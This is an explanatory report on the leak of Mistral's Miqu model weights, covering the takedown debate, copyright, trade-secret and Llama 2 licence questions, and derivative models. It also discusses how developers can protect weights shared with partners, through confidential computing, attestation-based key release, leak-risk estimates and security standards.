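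The participant did not say where the name came from, and no Mistral document seems to contain it. It may come from the optional settings in the leaked files, but that would not make it reliable. Anyone who had seen Miqu's size and prompt format could also have invented it.

A similar label appears in PromptLayer's *MIstral-QUantized-70b_Miqu-1-70b-iMat.GGUF*, which describes Nexesenex's recompressed copy of Miqu as a version of the "Mistral Medium Alpha model". This is not independent confirmation, because PromptLayer was summarising a hobbyist's upload, and the hobbyist may have picked up "alpha" from the same rumour. "Mistral Medium Alpha" also presupposes the link to Medium that needs to be proved, whereas the name "mistral-70b-instruct-alpha01" does not mention Medium.

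### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mensch's statement was brief, and Mistral does not appear to have added to it. The following facts are still not public:

- the name of the customer and of the employee
- whether that employee was miqudev, or passed the files to someone else who uploaded them
- how many customers received the weights, beyond "a few"
- when they received them, and whether the copies were already quantised
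- what their contracts said about copying, security and confidentiality
- how Mistral traced the leak
- whether the employee or the customer faced any consequences

Mensch mentioned four clients in September, which gives a rough idea of how many received this model, but some of those four may never have received it, and other clients may have joined before January.

One participant in the discussion of the attribution request wanted Mistral to release the full-precision model "now that the cat is out of the bag". Some time later, in *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, Nexesenex asked the company to publish "Mistral Medium (Miqu?)" for people whose computers could not run Mistral Large. Mistral gave no visible answer to either request. About ten months after the leak, the chief executive's Hugging Face profile, *Arthur Mensch*, still listed the attribution request as his only activity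 on Miqu's page.

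## Takedown, licences and reuse after the leak

Arthur Mensch responded to the leak by proposing a joking edit to Miqu's model card on Hugging Face. Mistral could have demanded the model's removal, as Meta had done after a similar leak in 2023, but no such request has come to light. The files stayed online, and by April 2025 users had built about a hundred further models from one copy alone. Mistral never licensed the files or their reuse, and it is still unclear whether users needed a licence.

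### The attribution request

Mensch's edit, "Might consider attribution", had no description. It put "Leaked from" at the top of the card, above a large M drawn in block characters, presumably Mistral's logo. *miqu 70b* shows the result. The drawing takes up nearly all of the card's 8.5 kilobytes because it contains well over two thousand block characters, each three bytes long.

The repository's history shows that Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote the words, not miqudev. The card was the same size in Mensch's proposed version as after miqudev accepted it. In a later edit, *Fix markdown compliance*, miqudev moved the page title above the drawing and left "Leaked from" as it was. A user called modster later added a video, miku.mp4. Hugging Face therefore counts Mensch, miqudev and modster as the repository's three contributors.

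The edit requested credit but gave no permission to use the model, and its words "Leaked from" could hardly be taken as a licence because they described the release as unauthorised. It did signal that Mistral would not contest the files' distribution. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* noted that Mensch had not demanded a takedown, and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to get the model removed.

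If Mistral privately requested a takedown, the request had no visible effect. In April 2025, miqudev's repository still listed all three files. In May 2026, a third-party mirror of miqudev's page still gave commands for downloading and running the model. A mirror can lag behind the original, but the files were probably still there.

### The dispute over removal

Hugging Face had little legal reason to act on its own. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website can avoid liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. If Mistral sent no complaint, this procedure never began.

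In Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked the site to take Miqu down unless the uploader explained in detail, by some deadline, where it came from. The user argued that Mistral had earned respect by sharing its earlier models, and that tolerating the leak would set a precedent that might discourage other companies from publishing on Hugging Face.

Most of the replies were hostile. Several people argued that removal was pointless. One of them was already sharing the files by torrent, and another promised to upload them again. Others saw the leak as a public good because outsiders could study and improve a strong model that a company had kept private. One asked Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before removing anything, since the company didn't seem to mind.

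Another reply claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. Meta did release Llama 2 on more generous terms less than five months after that leak, but the user offered no evidence that the leak caused the release. Even if it did, a good outcome for Meta's users would not show that Mistral could safely trust its customers with weights.

Users had the same disagreement when discussing arthurmensch's edit. One suggested that Mistral open its models and live on donations, and argued that withholding the original made no sense now that several people had made 16-bit copies. Someone replied angrily that Miqu was a "STOLEN model" and compared the demand to asking a games company to publish its source code because somebody had reverse-engineered the game. The same person thought Mistral might have held the model back because of faults users hadn't noticed.

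The strongest argument against removal was practical. As the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, says of open models, a platform can delete weights, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them by other means. A takedown would still have made Miqu harder to find and given companies a clearer warning not to build on it. The fear of a bad precedent is hard to test. Mistral continued to publish open models on Hugging Face.

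### Meta's takedowns in 2023

Meta reacted very differently when the weights of its first LLaMA model, which it had given only to approved researchers, appeared online on 3 March 2023. Within three days it was sending takedown requests to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced one of these requests publicly on the site's behalf and asked both Meta and the uploader to comment "for accountability and transparency". Hugging Face removed the copies.

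On 20 March 2023, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a DMCA notice against llama-dl, a repository with a script that downloaded the LLaMA weights from elsewhere (Meta, 2023). Because users had made so many copies, and Meta alleged that most of them also infringed, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

None of this showed that Meta owned a copyright in the weights. Meta stated in the notice that it was "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights", and GitHub did not have to verify this. An uploader who disagrees can send a counter-notice, after which the material normally goes back up unless the complainant sues. A GitHub page reproduces Meta's letter below a request to draft a counter-notice arguing that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable, a question no court decided.

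Participants in a licensing discussion opened by mrfakename contrasted the two companies. One thought that using Miqu was morally wrong but that Mistral would spend less on training a better model than on suing an unlimited number of people. That may well have been Mistral's reasoning, though the company has not explained its decision. Mensch described Miqu as an old model, and Mistral would have lost goodwill by fighting the hobbyists who had made the company popular.

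The DMCA works better for source code than for weights. Freire's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* reports that Anthropic used it to remove more than 8,000 copies of the code for its programming tool Claude Code, after accidentally exposing the code on 31 March 2026. Copyright is well established for code that people write, but not for weights.

### Whether copyright protects weights

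It is settled that US copyright requires a human author, but lawyers disagree about how this applies to model weights. Nobody at Mistral chose the individual values of Miqu's 69 billion weights, because software calculated them during training. In the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, lawyers at Sidley Austin conclude for this reason that trained weights are "unlikely to be copyrightable".

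Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give a second reason why copyright may not protect model weights. Weights can be seen as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes protection as unlikely but notes that there is no settled precedent. According to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights as of mid-2026.

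A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, the training method and the settings, and that these choices shaped the result. Similarly, a photographer can own the copyright in a picture because of creative decisions about the shot, without placing each dot. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether a trainer's choices are enough for authorship. But a developer makes most of these choices to get a model that works well, and a court might see them as engineering instead of creative expression.

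The answer could also differ between countries. *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (Chiruvolu, Kirk et al., 2026) reports that major jurisdictions differ on how far the law protects AI tools. The European Union, where Mistral is based, has a separate right for databases, which the United States lacks. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* examines whether weights could qualify. A database needs a systematic or methodical arrangement of independent items, and weights may not count as independent because a single weight means nothing to a human reader. But a program can easily look up any weight in a file, and the EU's highest court has accepted a topographical map as a database. The right also depends on investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, so Mistral would have to show that training does one of these things and does not simply create new numbers.

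Even if Mistral has no copyright in Miqu, somebody else might have one in part of it, because models can memorise passages from their training texts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, downloading the weights makes another copy and can itself infringe. The claim would belong to the author of the memorised text. Nobody has shown that Miqu contains such a text, and a defence such as fair use might apply.

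### Whether a trade secret survives a leak

With copyright so uncertain, developers rely mainly on secrecy. US law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a blog post from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" this definition. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) is more cautious, saying they "potentially" do. EU law uses a very similar definition.

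Giving model weights to customers doesn't by itself end trade secret protection. Written Description explains that courts place considerable emphasis on contracts that restrict what recipients may do. If Mistral's early customers had signed confidentiality agreements, Miqu was probably still a trade secret on 25 January 2024. But a defendant could have quoted Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

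Mistral's legal position quickly worsened after the upload. US courts have generally held that a trade secret is lost for good once it enters the public domain, regardless of who disclosed it. It is debatable how many people must see something before it is generally known, and a company that gets a file removed within hours has a better case. But Miqu stayed on one of the most popular sites for AI models for years, so it is hard to see how its weights could still be called secret.

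Mistral could have sued the leaker for disclosing the trade secret, even though the disclosure ended its secrecy. Under US law, later recipients may also be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their source had used improper means, as JD Supra's *Concerns Related to DeepSeek's Training Techniques May Focus on IP Issues* explains.

The defence open to someone who downloaded Miqu depends on when they did so. Downloaders had only rumours that the model was stolen until Mensch confirmed it on 31 January. By then the files had been public for five days and copies were spreading in several formats, so someone who downloaded Miqu in February could argue that there was no secret left to misuse. An earlier downloader would have to argue about what they should have concluded from the rumours. No court has considered either defence for Miqu.

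### The customer's broken contract

The contract between Mistral and the early-access customer is not public. If it required confidentiality, as such contracts usually do, the leak was probably a breach, and Mistral could have claimed compensation from the customer. The employee who leaked the model may also have broken a duty to their employer.

People who found the files on Hugging Face had no contract with Mistral. A contract binds only the parties who made it, so Mistral could not enforce its customer's promises against them. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about AI companies' terms of use, which bind at most the people who deal with the company. Even against those people, the terms may be unenforceable, because some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. When they wrote, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction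 over its terms, though some had suspended accounts.

### What the Llama 2 licence required

Mistral was itself a Llama 2 licensee, since it had started from that model. On Miqu's page, a user called mrfakename asked whether Llama's restrictions applied to Miqu. Another user warned that without a licence, Miqu was proprietary by default. miqudev closed the thread without naming a licence.

The Llama 2 Community License Agreement, which Meta published with the model in July 2023, allows changes and commercial use on certain conditions. It covers derivative works as well as Meta's original model. The right-hand column of the table is based on the assumption that the agreement binds people who share Miqu.

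| Condition | Mistral | People sharing or altering Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Give each recipient of the model or a derivative a copy of the agreement | Should have sent one to every customer that received the weights | miqudev's repository contained none |
| Follow Meta's acceptable use policy | Applied to the retraining and to later use | Applies to their use too |
| Don't use Llama 2 or its output to improve other language models, except derivatives of Llama 2 | Could retrain Llama 2 itself | Can fine-tune Miqu, but training Mixtral on its answers might be a breach |
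| Get separate permission if the company had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out | Irrelevant to a three-month-old company | Irrelevant to hobbyists |

Distributors also had to keep a short copyright notice with all copies of Meta's materials, though it is debatable whether a heavily retrained model is still such a copy. Meta did not require developers to start a derivative's name with "Llama" until Llama 3 in April 2024, so Mistral did not have to use "Llama" in its model's name.

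It is not known whether Mistral gave its customers the agreement. If it did, they would have known that the model came from Llama 2 long before Mensch told the public. The same duty might apply to Mistral Medium if it also descended from Llama 2, which Mistral has never said. The duty arises when a company makes a derivative "available to a third party", and lawyers could disagree about whether selling answers through an API does that. Meta has made no public complaint about either model.

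Meta's Llama 2 licence lets developers own the modifications they make, at least as far as Meta is concerned, and it did not oblige Mistral to publish its work. Some open-source licences, by contrast, require anyone who distributes a modified program to release the changes on the same terms. Because Meta's permission covered only Meta's contribution, a Miqu user who followed every Llama 2 condition still had no permission from Mistral to use the results of its later training.

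The doubt about whether weights can be copyrighted affects Meta's licence as well as Mistral's rights. Henderson and Lemley argue that if weights have no copyright, a licence for them loses most of its force and has to work as an ordinary contract. That contract would still constrain Mistral, which presumably accepted the terms when it obtained Llama 2. Its hold would be much weaker on someone who downloaded Miqu without seeing the terms, even though the agreement treats any use of the model as acceptance.

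### Models built from Miqu

The lack of a licence did not stop people from reusing the model. Most started from 152334H's 16-bit copy. By April 2025, 152334H's page listed 102 models made from it:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Merges | 50 |
| Fine-tuned models | 25 |
| Quantised versions | 14 |
| Adapters (small add-on files that leave the model's own weights unchanged) | 13 |

Hugging Face compiles these lists from what uploaders declare, so they omit models whose uploaders named no parent or named a different copy. They also don't measure use. In the month before the count, people downloaded the 16-bit copy only 354 times.

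Senku was an early fine-tuned version of Miqu. Its Hugging Face page lists an EQ-Bench score of 84.89, too close to Miqu's 83.5 to show that Senku was better. Senku's maker offered the changes under CC-0, which waives all rights, and linked to a second repository that saved bandwidth. Limiting the waiver to the changes was sensible because the maker could give away only their own work. However, another version of the Hugging Face page is labelled "cc-by-2.0", a licence that requires credit, and does not limit that licence to the changes.

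Midnight Miqu became popular for stories and role-play. *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* describes how the user sophosympatheia merged 152334H's copy of Miqu with Midnight Rose, hoping to combine Midnight Rose's writing with Miqu's long context. The merged model accepted 32,768 tokens and stayed coherent in limited tests at 64,000.

The method was SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation. It treats two sets of weights, a and b, as arrows separated by an angle θ and moves a fraction t of the way from one to the other:

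merged weights = [sin((1 − t)θ) × a + sin(tθ) × b] / sin θ.

A plain average can shrink the weights. The average of two arrows of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint has length 1. The angle between two models with a common ancestor is usually small, so the two methods give almost the same result.

The largest versions repeat Miqu's layers. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* has 120 layers and 103 billion weights, and a second version by the same user, wolfram, has 140 layers and 120 billion weights. Neither contains more learned information than Miqu. In the 103B version, the middle 40 layers appear twice, which takes more memory and computing time. A third model, Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF*, alternates overlapping blocks of about 15 layers from Miqu and from another 70B model, lzlv.

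Hosting companies also offered the derivatives. On Replicate, which runs models for paying customers, spuuntries's upload, *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*, had about 14,100 runs. Another hosting company, Featherless, still listed 152334H's copy in June 2026.

### Licences from people who did not own the model

152334H added a "NOMERGE License" to the 16-bit copy. It is the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive, with "NOT" inserted before "merge" and an extra paragraph that forbids combining the weights with others. It still allows everything else, including selling copies. The wording was probably at least partly a joke.

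The licence almost certainly has no legal effect. If weights aren't protected by copyright, 152334H had nothing to license. If they are, the copyright belongs to Mistral and perhaps Meta, and neither had given 152334H permission to grant rights. Converting the files to another format was mechanical and is unlikely to have created a new right. The ban clearly didn't discourage people, since merges are the largest group on the page, though some may be older than the licence. The permissive part is more dangerous than the ban, because a company could mistake it for real permission to sell the model.

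Other uploaders dealt with the missing licence in different ways. The licence file of one derivative on Hugging Face contains little more than a statement that it has the same licence as Miqu, which had none. On the page for the 120B model, wolfram at first warned that it was based on a leaked asset, had no licence and was to be used at the reader's own risk. wolfram then replaced the warning with the argument that the weights are not copyrightable because a machine produced them, and that nobody can license them or restrict their use once someone has the files. The same argument appears on the page for the 103B version.

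Most of the American lawyers cited above expect courts to decide something close to the first part of that argument, though wolfram presents it as settled. The second part doesn't follow from the first. Trade secret law can restrict uncopyrightable information while it remains secret, a contract can bind someone who signed it, and authors may have rights in text a model has memorised. wolfram also argued on moral grounds that models trained on everyone's writing should be free for everyone to use. That is a case for changing the law or asking developers to publish their models, and it would apply equally to every closed model. wolfram still credited Mistral on the same page and urged readers to use the company's newer, official models.

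## Choosing how to give partners a model

Neither a takedown nor a lawsuit could have made Miqu secret again, so a developer has to guard against leaks before it hands over a model. This is fairly easy if the customer accepts an API, and harder if the customer wants to run the model on its own machines.

### Why customers ask for a copy

Mistral's founders expected this demand from the start. *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, which they wrote for investors in 2023, criticised rivals for offering models only through APIs. Customers had to send confidential data to a "black-box model", usually in a public cloud, and personal data that left the country could fall under foreign law. Customers also couldn't inspect the model or connect it closely to their other software. The memo later appeared online, and Every's *Mistral AI Memo Review* credits the news site Sifted with obtaining it.

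Google Cloud gives similar reasons why some organisations keep their data on their own premises: regulation, national control over data, the delay in reaching a distant data centre, and the volume of data. NVIDIA adds that customers want predictable costs and less dependence on APIs that charge by use. Both companies sell to this market, so they have an interest in stressing the demand. But there are many buyers. According to Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies courts on-premises AI workloads from workstation to data center*, Dell counted more than 5,000 customers for its AI systems in May 2026.

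Mistral wrote in the memo that the architecture and weights of its models, whether open or licensed, would "always be accessible to our customers". The company would keep its strongest models for "negotiated access", but it planned to give "full access to our best (non-open source) model" to integrators, firms that build software systems for other companies.

Mistral's founders planned to share closed weights before they had trained any models, which makes Mensch's remark that the company had distributed the leaked model "quite openly" less puzzling. That plan doesn't show that the customer behind the leak was an integrator.

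### Who can copy the weights

A developer can give a partner access to a model in roughly five ways. The developer's own staff can usually copy the weights in all of them, so the table lists only who else can.

| Way of giving access | Who else can copy the weights |
|---|---|
| API | Anyone who breaks into the developer's servers |
| Model in the partner's cloud account | The cloud provider, and the partner if it has administrator rights |
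| Encrypted weights in protected memory | Anyone who obtains the decryption key or defeats the hardware |
| Plain weights under contract | Anyone at the partner who can read the files, and anyone who breaks into its servers |
| Open release | Everyone |

The cloud account is the easiest option for developers to misjudge. If the partner administers the virtual machine that runs the model, it can copy the files from the disk, so this is no safer than sending them. If the cloud provider runs the model as a managed service, the partner sees only an API, but the provider holds a copy and the developer has to trust the provider instead of the partner.

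Mistral presumably gave its early-access customers plain weights under contract, though the terms are not public. A contract gives the partner a reason to be careful, but it does not prevent an employee from copying a file.

### How confidential computing releases a key

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt the memory of one program or virtual machine with keys that the operating system and the administrator don't have. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

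The developer also needs to know that the customer's machine is running the agreed software and not a program that saves the weights to disk. For this, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describe similar procedures for releasing a key:

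1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the customer. It keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. The customer starts the protected environment. The hardware calculates a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint, for each piece of software it loads.
3. The program inside the environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an attestation that contains the hashes and the public key. The graphics processor (GPU) supplies a report on its own state.
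4. The key service checks that the signatures come from genuine hardware and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. It can ask the chipmakers' own services to check their part of the evidence.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program that holds the private key can read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering the customer's questions.

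If an administrator at the customer adds one line to the program to write the decrypted weights to disk, the program's hash changes. It no longer matches, so the key service doesn't release the decryption key and the weights stay encrypted. Intercepting the reply in step 5 doesn't help either, because the private key never leaves the protected memory.

The procedure depends on who controls the key service. If it runs in the customer's cloud account, a customer's administrator could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore warn that only the model's owner should control a key service protected solely by software rules. They also describe running the key service inside its own protected environment, which is harder to build. A site with no internet connection would need a similar setup, since it can't contact the developer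 for a key.

The developer must also keep the list of approved versions up to date. If it finds a flaw in an old version but leaves that version on the list, an attacker can start the old software, pass the check and exploit the flaw. Both sides need to audit the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it, because the same program handles the developer's weights and the customer's data.

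### What the protection costs

Measurements of the loss of speed differ widely:

| Study | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% less output |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | NVIDIA H100 | 15–17% less output at a fixed rate of requests |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | NVIDIA B200 | 1–3% less with well-configured software, 30–40% less with standard software |

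Wang and colleagues report larger percentages, 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for a bigger model, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. This is useful for planning because it gives the extra capacity a customer needs for the same output. A service that needs ten GPUs without protection would need about twelve or thirteen with it. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

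Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, explain why software makes such a difference. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each instruction it receives from the main processor passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. In a simulated model that needed about 181 instructions for each step, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled all the instructions into one.

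### What it can't prevent

The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD processors that also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment cost less than $1,000. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. The attack matters most for models on a customer's premises, where the customer controls the building and the servers.

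Even so, confidential computing would make a leak like Miqu's much harder. An employee with ordinary access to the server would find only encrypted files, and would need specialist skills and time alone with the hardware to extract the weights. The protection is weaker against a customer that wants the weights and is willing to attack its own machines.

NVIDIA also warns that confidential computing doesn't fix flaws in the approved program or stop the customer from switching the machine off. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a product for running its models, doesn't cover attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing the chip, or traffic patterns, so an observer may still learn when and how much someone uses the model. And a customer can always collect the model's answers to train an imitation, as with an API.

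Not every chip supports the technique. elsiejang1 noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* in early 2026 that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not. Large models also need many chips working together, and the connections between them have to be encrypted too. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

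### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Google has gone furthest in putting a leading closed model in customers' buildings. Its Google Distributed Cloud is a system customers can install in their own data centres. On 27 August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on a version of the system with no outside connection (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes using confidential virtual machines and attestation to protect the weights and customers' prompts in the connected version.

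In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with confidential computing, and said that SpaceXAI would bring its models to Dell's systems with the same protection. Smaller companies also use confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes how Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted on customers' premises.

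A model that runs on a customer's premises does not necessarily have this protection. ServeTheHome listed OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Reflection and Mistral among developers that had announced on-premises models through Dell, and noted that Anthropic was missing. Some of these models, such as Reflection's, have open weights and need no protection from copying. Most of the evidence that the closed models are protected comes from the companies selling them, and previews and announcements are weak evidence of how well the protection works in daily use.

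### How the risk grows with the number of people

With plain weights, the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people can copy the files. Suppose a developer gives a model to 10 partners, 20 people at each partner have access, and every person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. These numbers are invented. If the people act independently, the chance that nobody leaks the model in a year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 82%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

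1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%.

The developer would probably trust any one of these people, but it should still expect a leak about once every five years. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Situation | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 partners, 20 people each, one year | 18.1% |
| Half the chance per person | 9.5% |
| 4 partners instead of 10 | 7.7% |
| Access for three months instead of a year | 4.9% |
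| 3 people per partner instead of 20 | 3.0% |

Reducing the number of people at each partner who can access the model files is often the easiest of these changes. Most employees who use a model need only its answers, so the partner can set up an internal API and let a few administrators handle the files. Vetting, access logs and watermarks lower the chance that any one person will leak the model, mainly by making people expect to be caught. Contract penalties work the same way.

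A time limit is hard to enforce with unencrypted weights, because the developer can't check that the partner has deleted every copy. Confidential computing makes a time limit more realistic, because the key service can refuse to release the decryption key the next time the machine starts. It also reduces the number of partner employees who could leak the weights, leaving mainly those who could attack the hardware. The people who run the developer's key service remain a risk.

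The simple formula leaves out burglars of the digital kind. If each partner also has a 1% chance per year that an outsider breaks in and takes the weights, the total risk rises from 18% to

1 − 0.999^200 × 0.99^10 ≈ 26%.

Cutting access to three people per partner would then reduce the risk only to about 12%, because the partners' servers could still be broken into. A developer should also consider how many partners it has and how well they secure their servers. The risks are also not independent, because publicity about a model can make everyone with access more likely to leak it at the same time.

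### Why quantising a copy doesn't protect it

Mensch described the leaked model as quantised. Quantisation doesn't protect a model from being leaked, because the same people can still copy the file, and its smaller size makes copying easier. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, uploading Miqu's 48.8 GB file would take about 65 minutes, while uploading the full 138 GB model would take about three hours.

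The five-bit file was also good enough for hobbyists to build about a hundred models from it. The developer still keeps the exact original weights, which are a somewhat better starting point for further training. Compressing the model further would make a stolen copy less useful, but it would reduce the usefulness of the partner's copy just as much.

### The LLaMA and SDXL leaks

Two other developers lost control of restricted weights in 2023. Both gave the files to many people outside the company without using confidential computing.

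Meta approved researchers one by one for access to its first LLaMA models, but somebody posted a download link on 4chan a week after the company announced them. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to the model's official GitHub page. Meta sent takedown notices and defended its approach, telling CyberScoop that it could "balance responsibility and openness".

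Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". The public still had only limited access, while any malicious person who looked for the model could find it. Sharing weights under restrictions generally has this problem, because the restrictions still bind honest users after a leak.

SDXL 0.9 was an image generator from the London company Stability AI. In late June 2023, Stability AI offered the weights for research only, to people who applied with an academic email address, and said it would release the finished model openly in mid-July. Some testers and creators also had early access. The weights leaked within about three weeks. A dated guide to the release from Civitai (2023), a site for sharing image models, shows that SDXL 0.9 was on torrent sites by 9 July. Civitai also warned of malicious files disguised as the model.

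At Stability AI's request, Hugging Face staff member multimodalart asked a user to remove leaked SDXL files, and the user deleted them. But by 9 July Stability AI had let everyone download the model under its research licence. Two days later it required applications again but accepted all of them. It released version 1.0 on 26 July. Civitai's guide doesn't give the reason for the change, though turning applicants away would have achieved little once the files were on torrent sites.

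| | LLaMA | SDXL 0.9 | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the weights | Approved researchers | Approved researchers, testers and creators | A few early customers |
| Time from first sharing to leak | 7 days | At most about three weeks | At most about four months |
| Developer's response | Takedowns | Takedown request, then wider access | Asked for attribution |
| Next release | Llama 2, open, after four and a half months | SDXL 1.0, open, within three weeks | Mistral Large, closed, after one month |

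The two models that went to large groups of applicants leaked within weeks, though three cases are too few to prove a pattern and nobody knows how many people had access in each. The developers knew who the recipients were because they had approved the applicants, but they could not control what the recipients did with the files.

### When a leak is expensive

The leak seems to have done Mistral little harm. Mensch said the model was already old, and a month after the leak the company replaced it at the top of its range with Mistral Large. The model used Meta's design, so rivals could learn little from the files about how Mistral built its own models. Businesses also had reasons to keep paying for the API, since the leaked copy had no licence or support and needed expensive hardware. There are no public figures on how many customers stopped paying.

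The leak would have hurt Mistral more if Miqu had been its newest model and its only advantage over competitors. It would also have been worse if the files had revealed a new architecture, or if Mistral had trained the model on a partner's private records, which the model might then reproduce for strangers. Leaks also put more money at risk as training costs rise. Epoch AI, a research group cited by VentureBeat, estimated that the cost of training leading models had risen 2.4-fold each year since 2016, or about 14-fold every three years.

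For a commercial model, the developer can compare the expected loss from a leak with the cost of protection. If a leak would cost $1 million and has an 18% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $180,000 a year, so spending $400,000 a year on extra hardware for confidential computing would not be worthwhile. If a leak would cost $50 million, the expected loss rises to about $9 million a year, and the hardware would be cheap even if it prevented only some leaks.

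This comparison doesn't work for a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If the weights leaked, the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company, and the developer could not withdraw the weights, monitor their use, or stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its refusals. A developer should not give partners plain weights of such a model, however good the contract.

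### Security levels and laws

The most widely used standard for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, a US research institute. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, according to Irregular's summary of the same name. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 is for attacks by the most capable states. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, places insiders and organised cybercriminals at level 3, which is roughly the threat that Mistral faced from its customer's employee.

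RAND's levels apply to the weights wherever they are, so a developer can't sensibly claim level 3 if a partner keeps a copy on a level 1 server. Partners can also be a route to theft. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists suppliers with access to information and people with officially approved access among the ways to steal weights, alongside bribery and extortion. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, for levels 4 and 5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks. After TEE.fail, that condition would be hard to meet on a server in a customer's own building.

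Researchers have since extended the framework. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in May 2026, sets detailed level 5 requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods behind a model, which a partner may partly learn from the model's architecture. Following any of these is voluntary.

Mistral has signed the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's security chapter covers only the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories agree to record every device and location that holds unreleased weights, to encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and to use confidential computing where feasible. These commitments appear to cover copies on a partner's machines, because a model that only a few customers have is not publicly available. But the code exempts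 models less capable than one anyone can already download.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't mention partners' copies, and it is debatable whether a model counts as unreleased once paying customers have it. Developers have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a leak like Miqu's would not qualify.

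Miqu would have been too small for either set of rules to apply. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²³ operations. Even if Mistral's retraining had doubled that, the total would have been about a sixth of the European threshold and a sixtieth of California's, which is 10²⁶.

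### Mistral's later Medium models

After the leak, Mistral continued to let customers run its models themselves and became more open about it. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it advertised that customers could host the model on their own systems with four or more GPUs.

In 2026 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5. Anyone can download the model, so a customer's employee can no longer leak it, but Mistral has to earn money from it in other ways, such as selling a complete system. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* reports that Mistral's platform runs on Dell racks with NVIDIA chips, for customers who want to keep control of their AI.

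## Marking copies so that a leak can be traced

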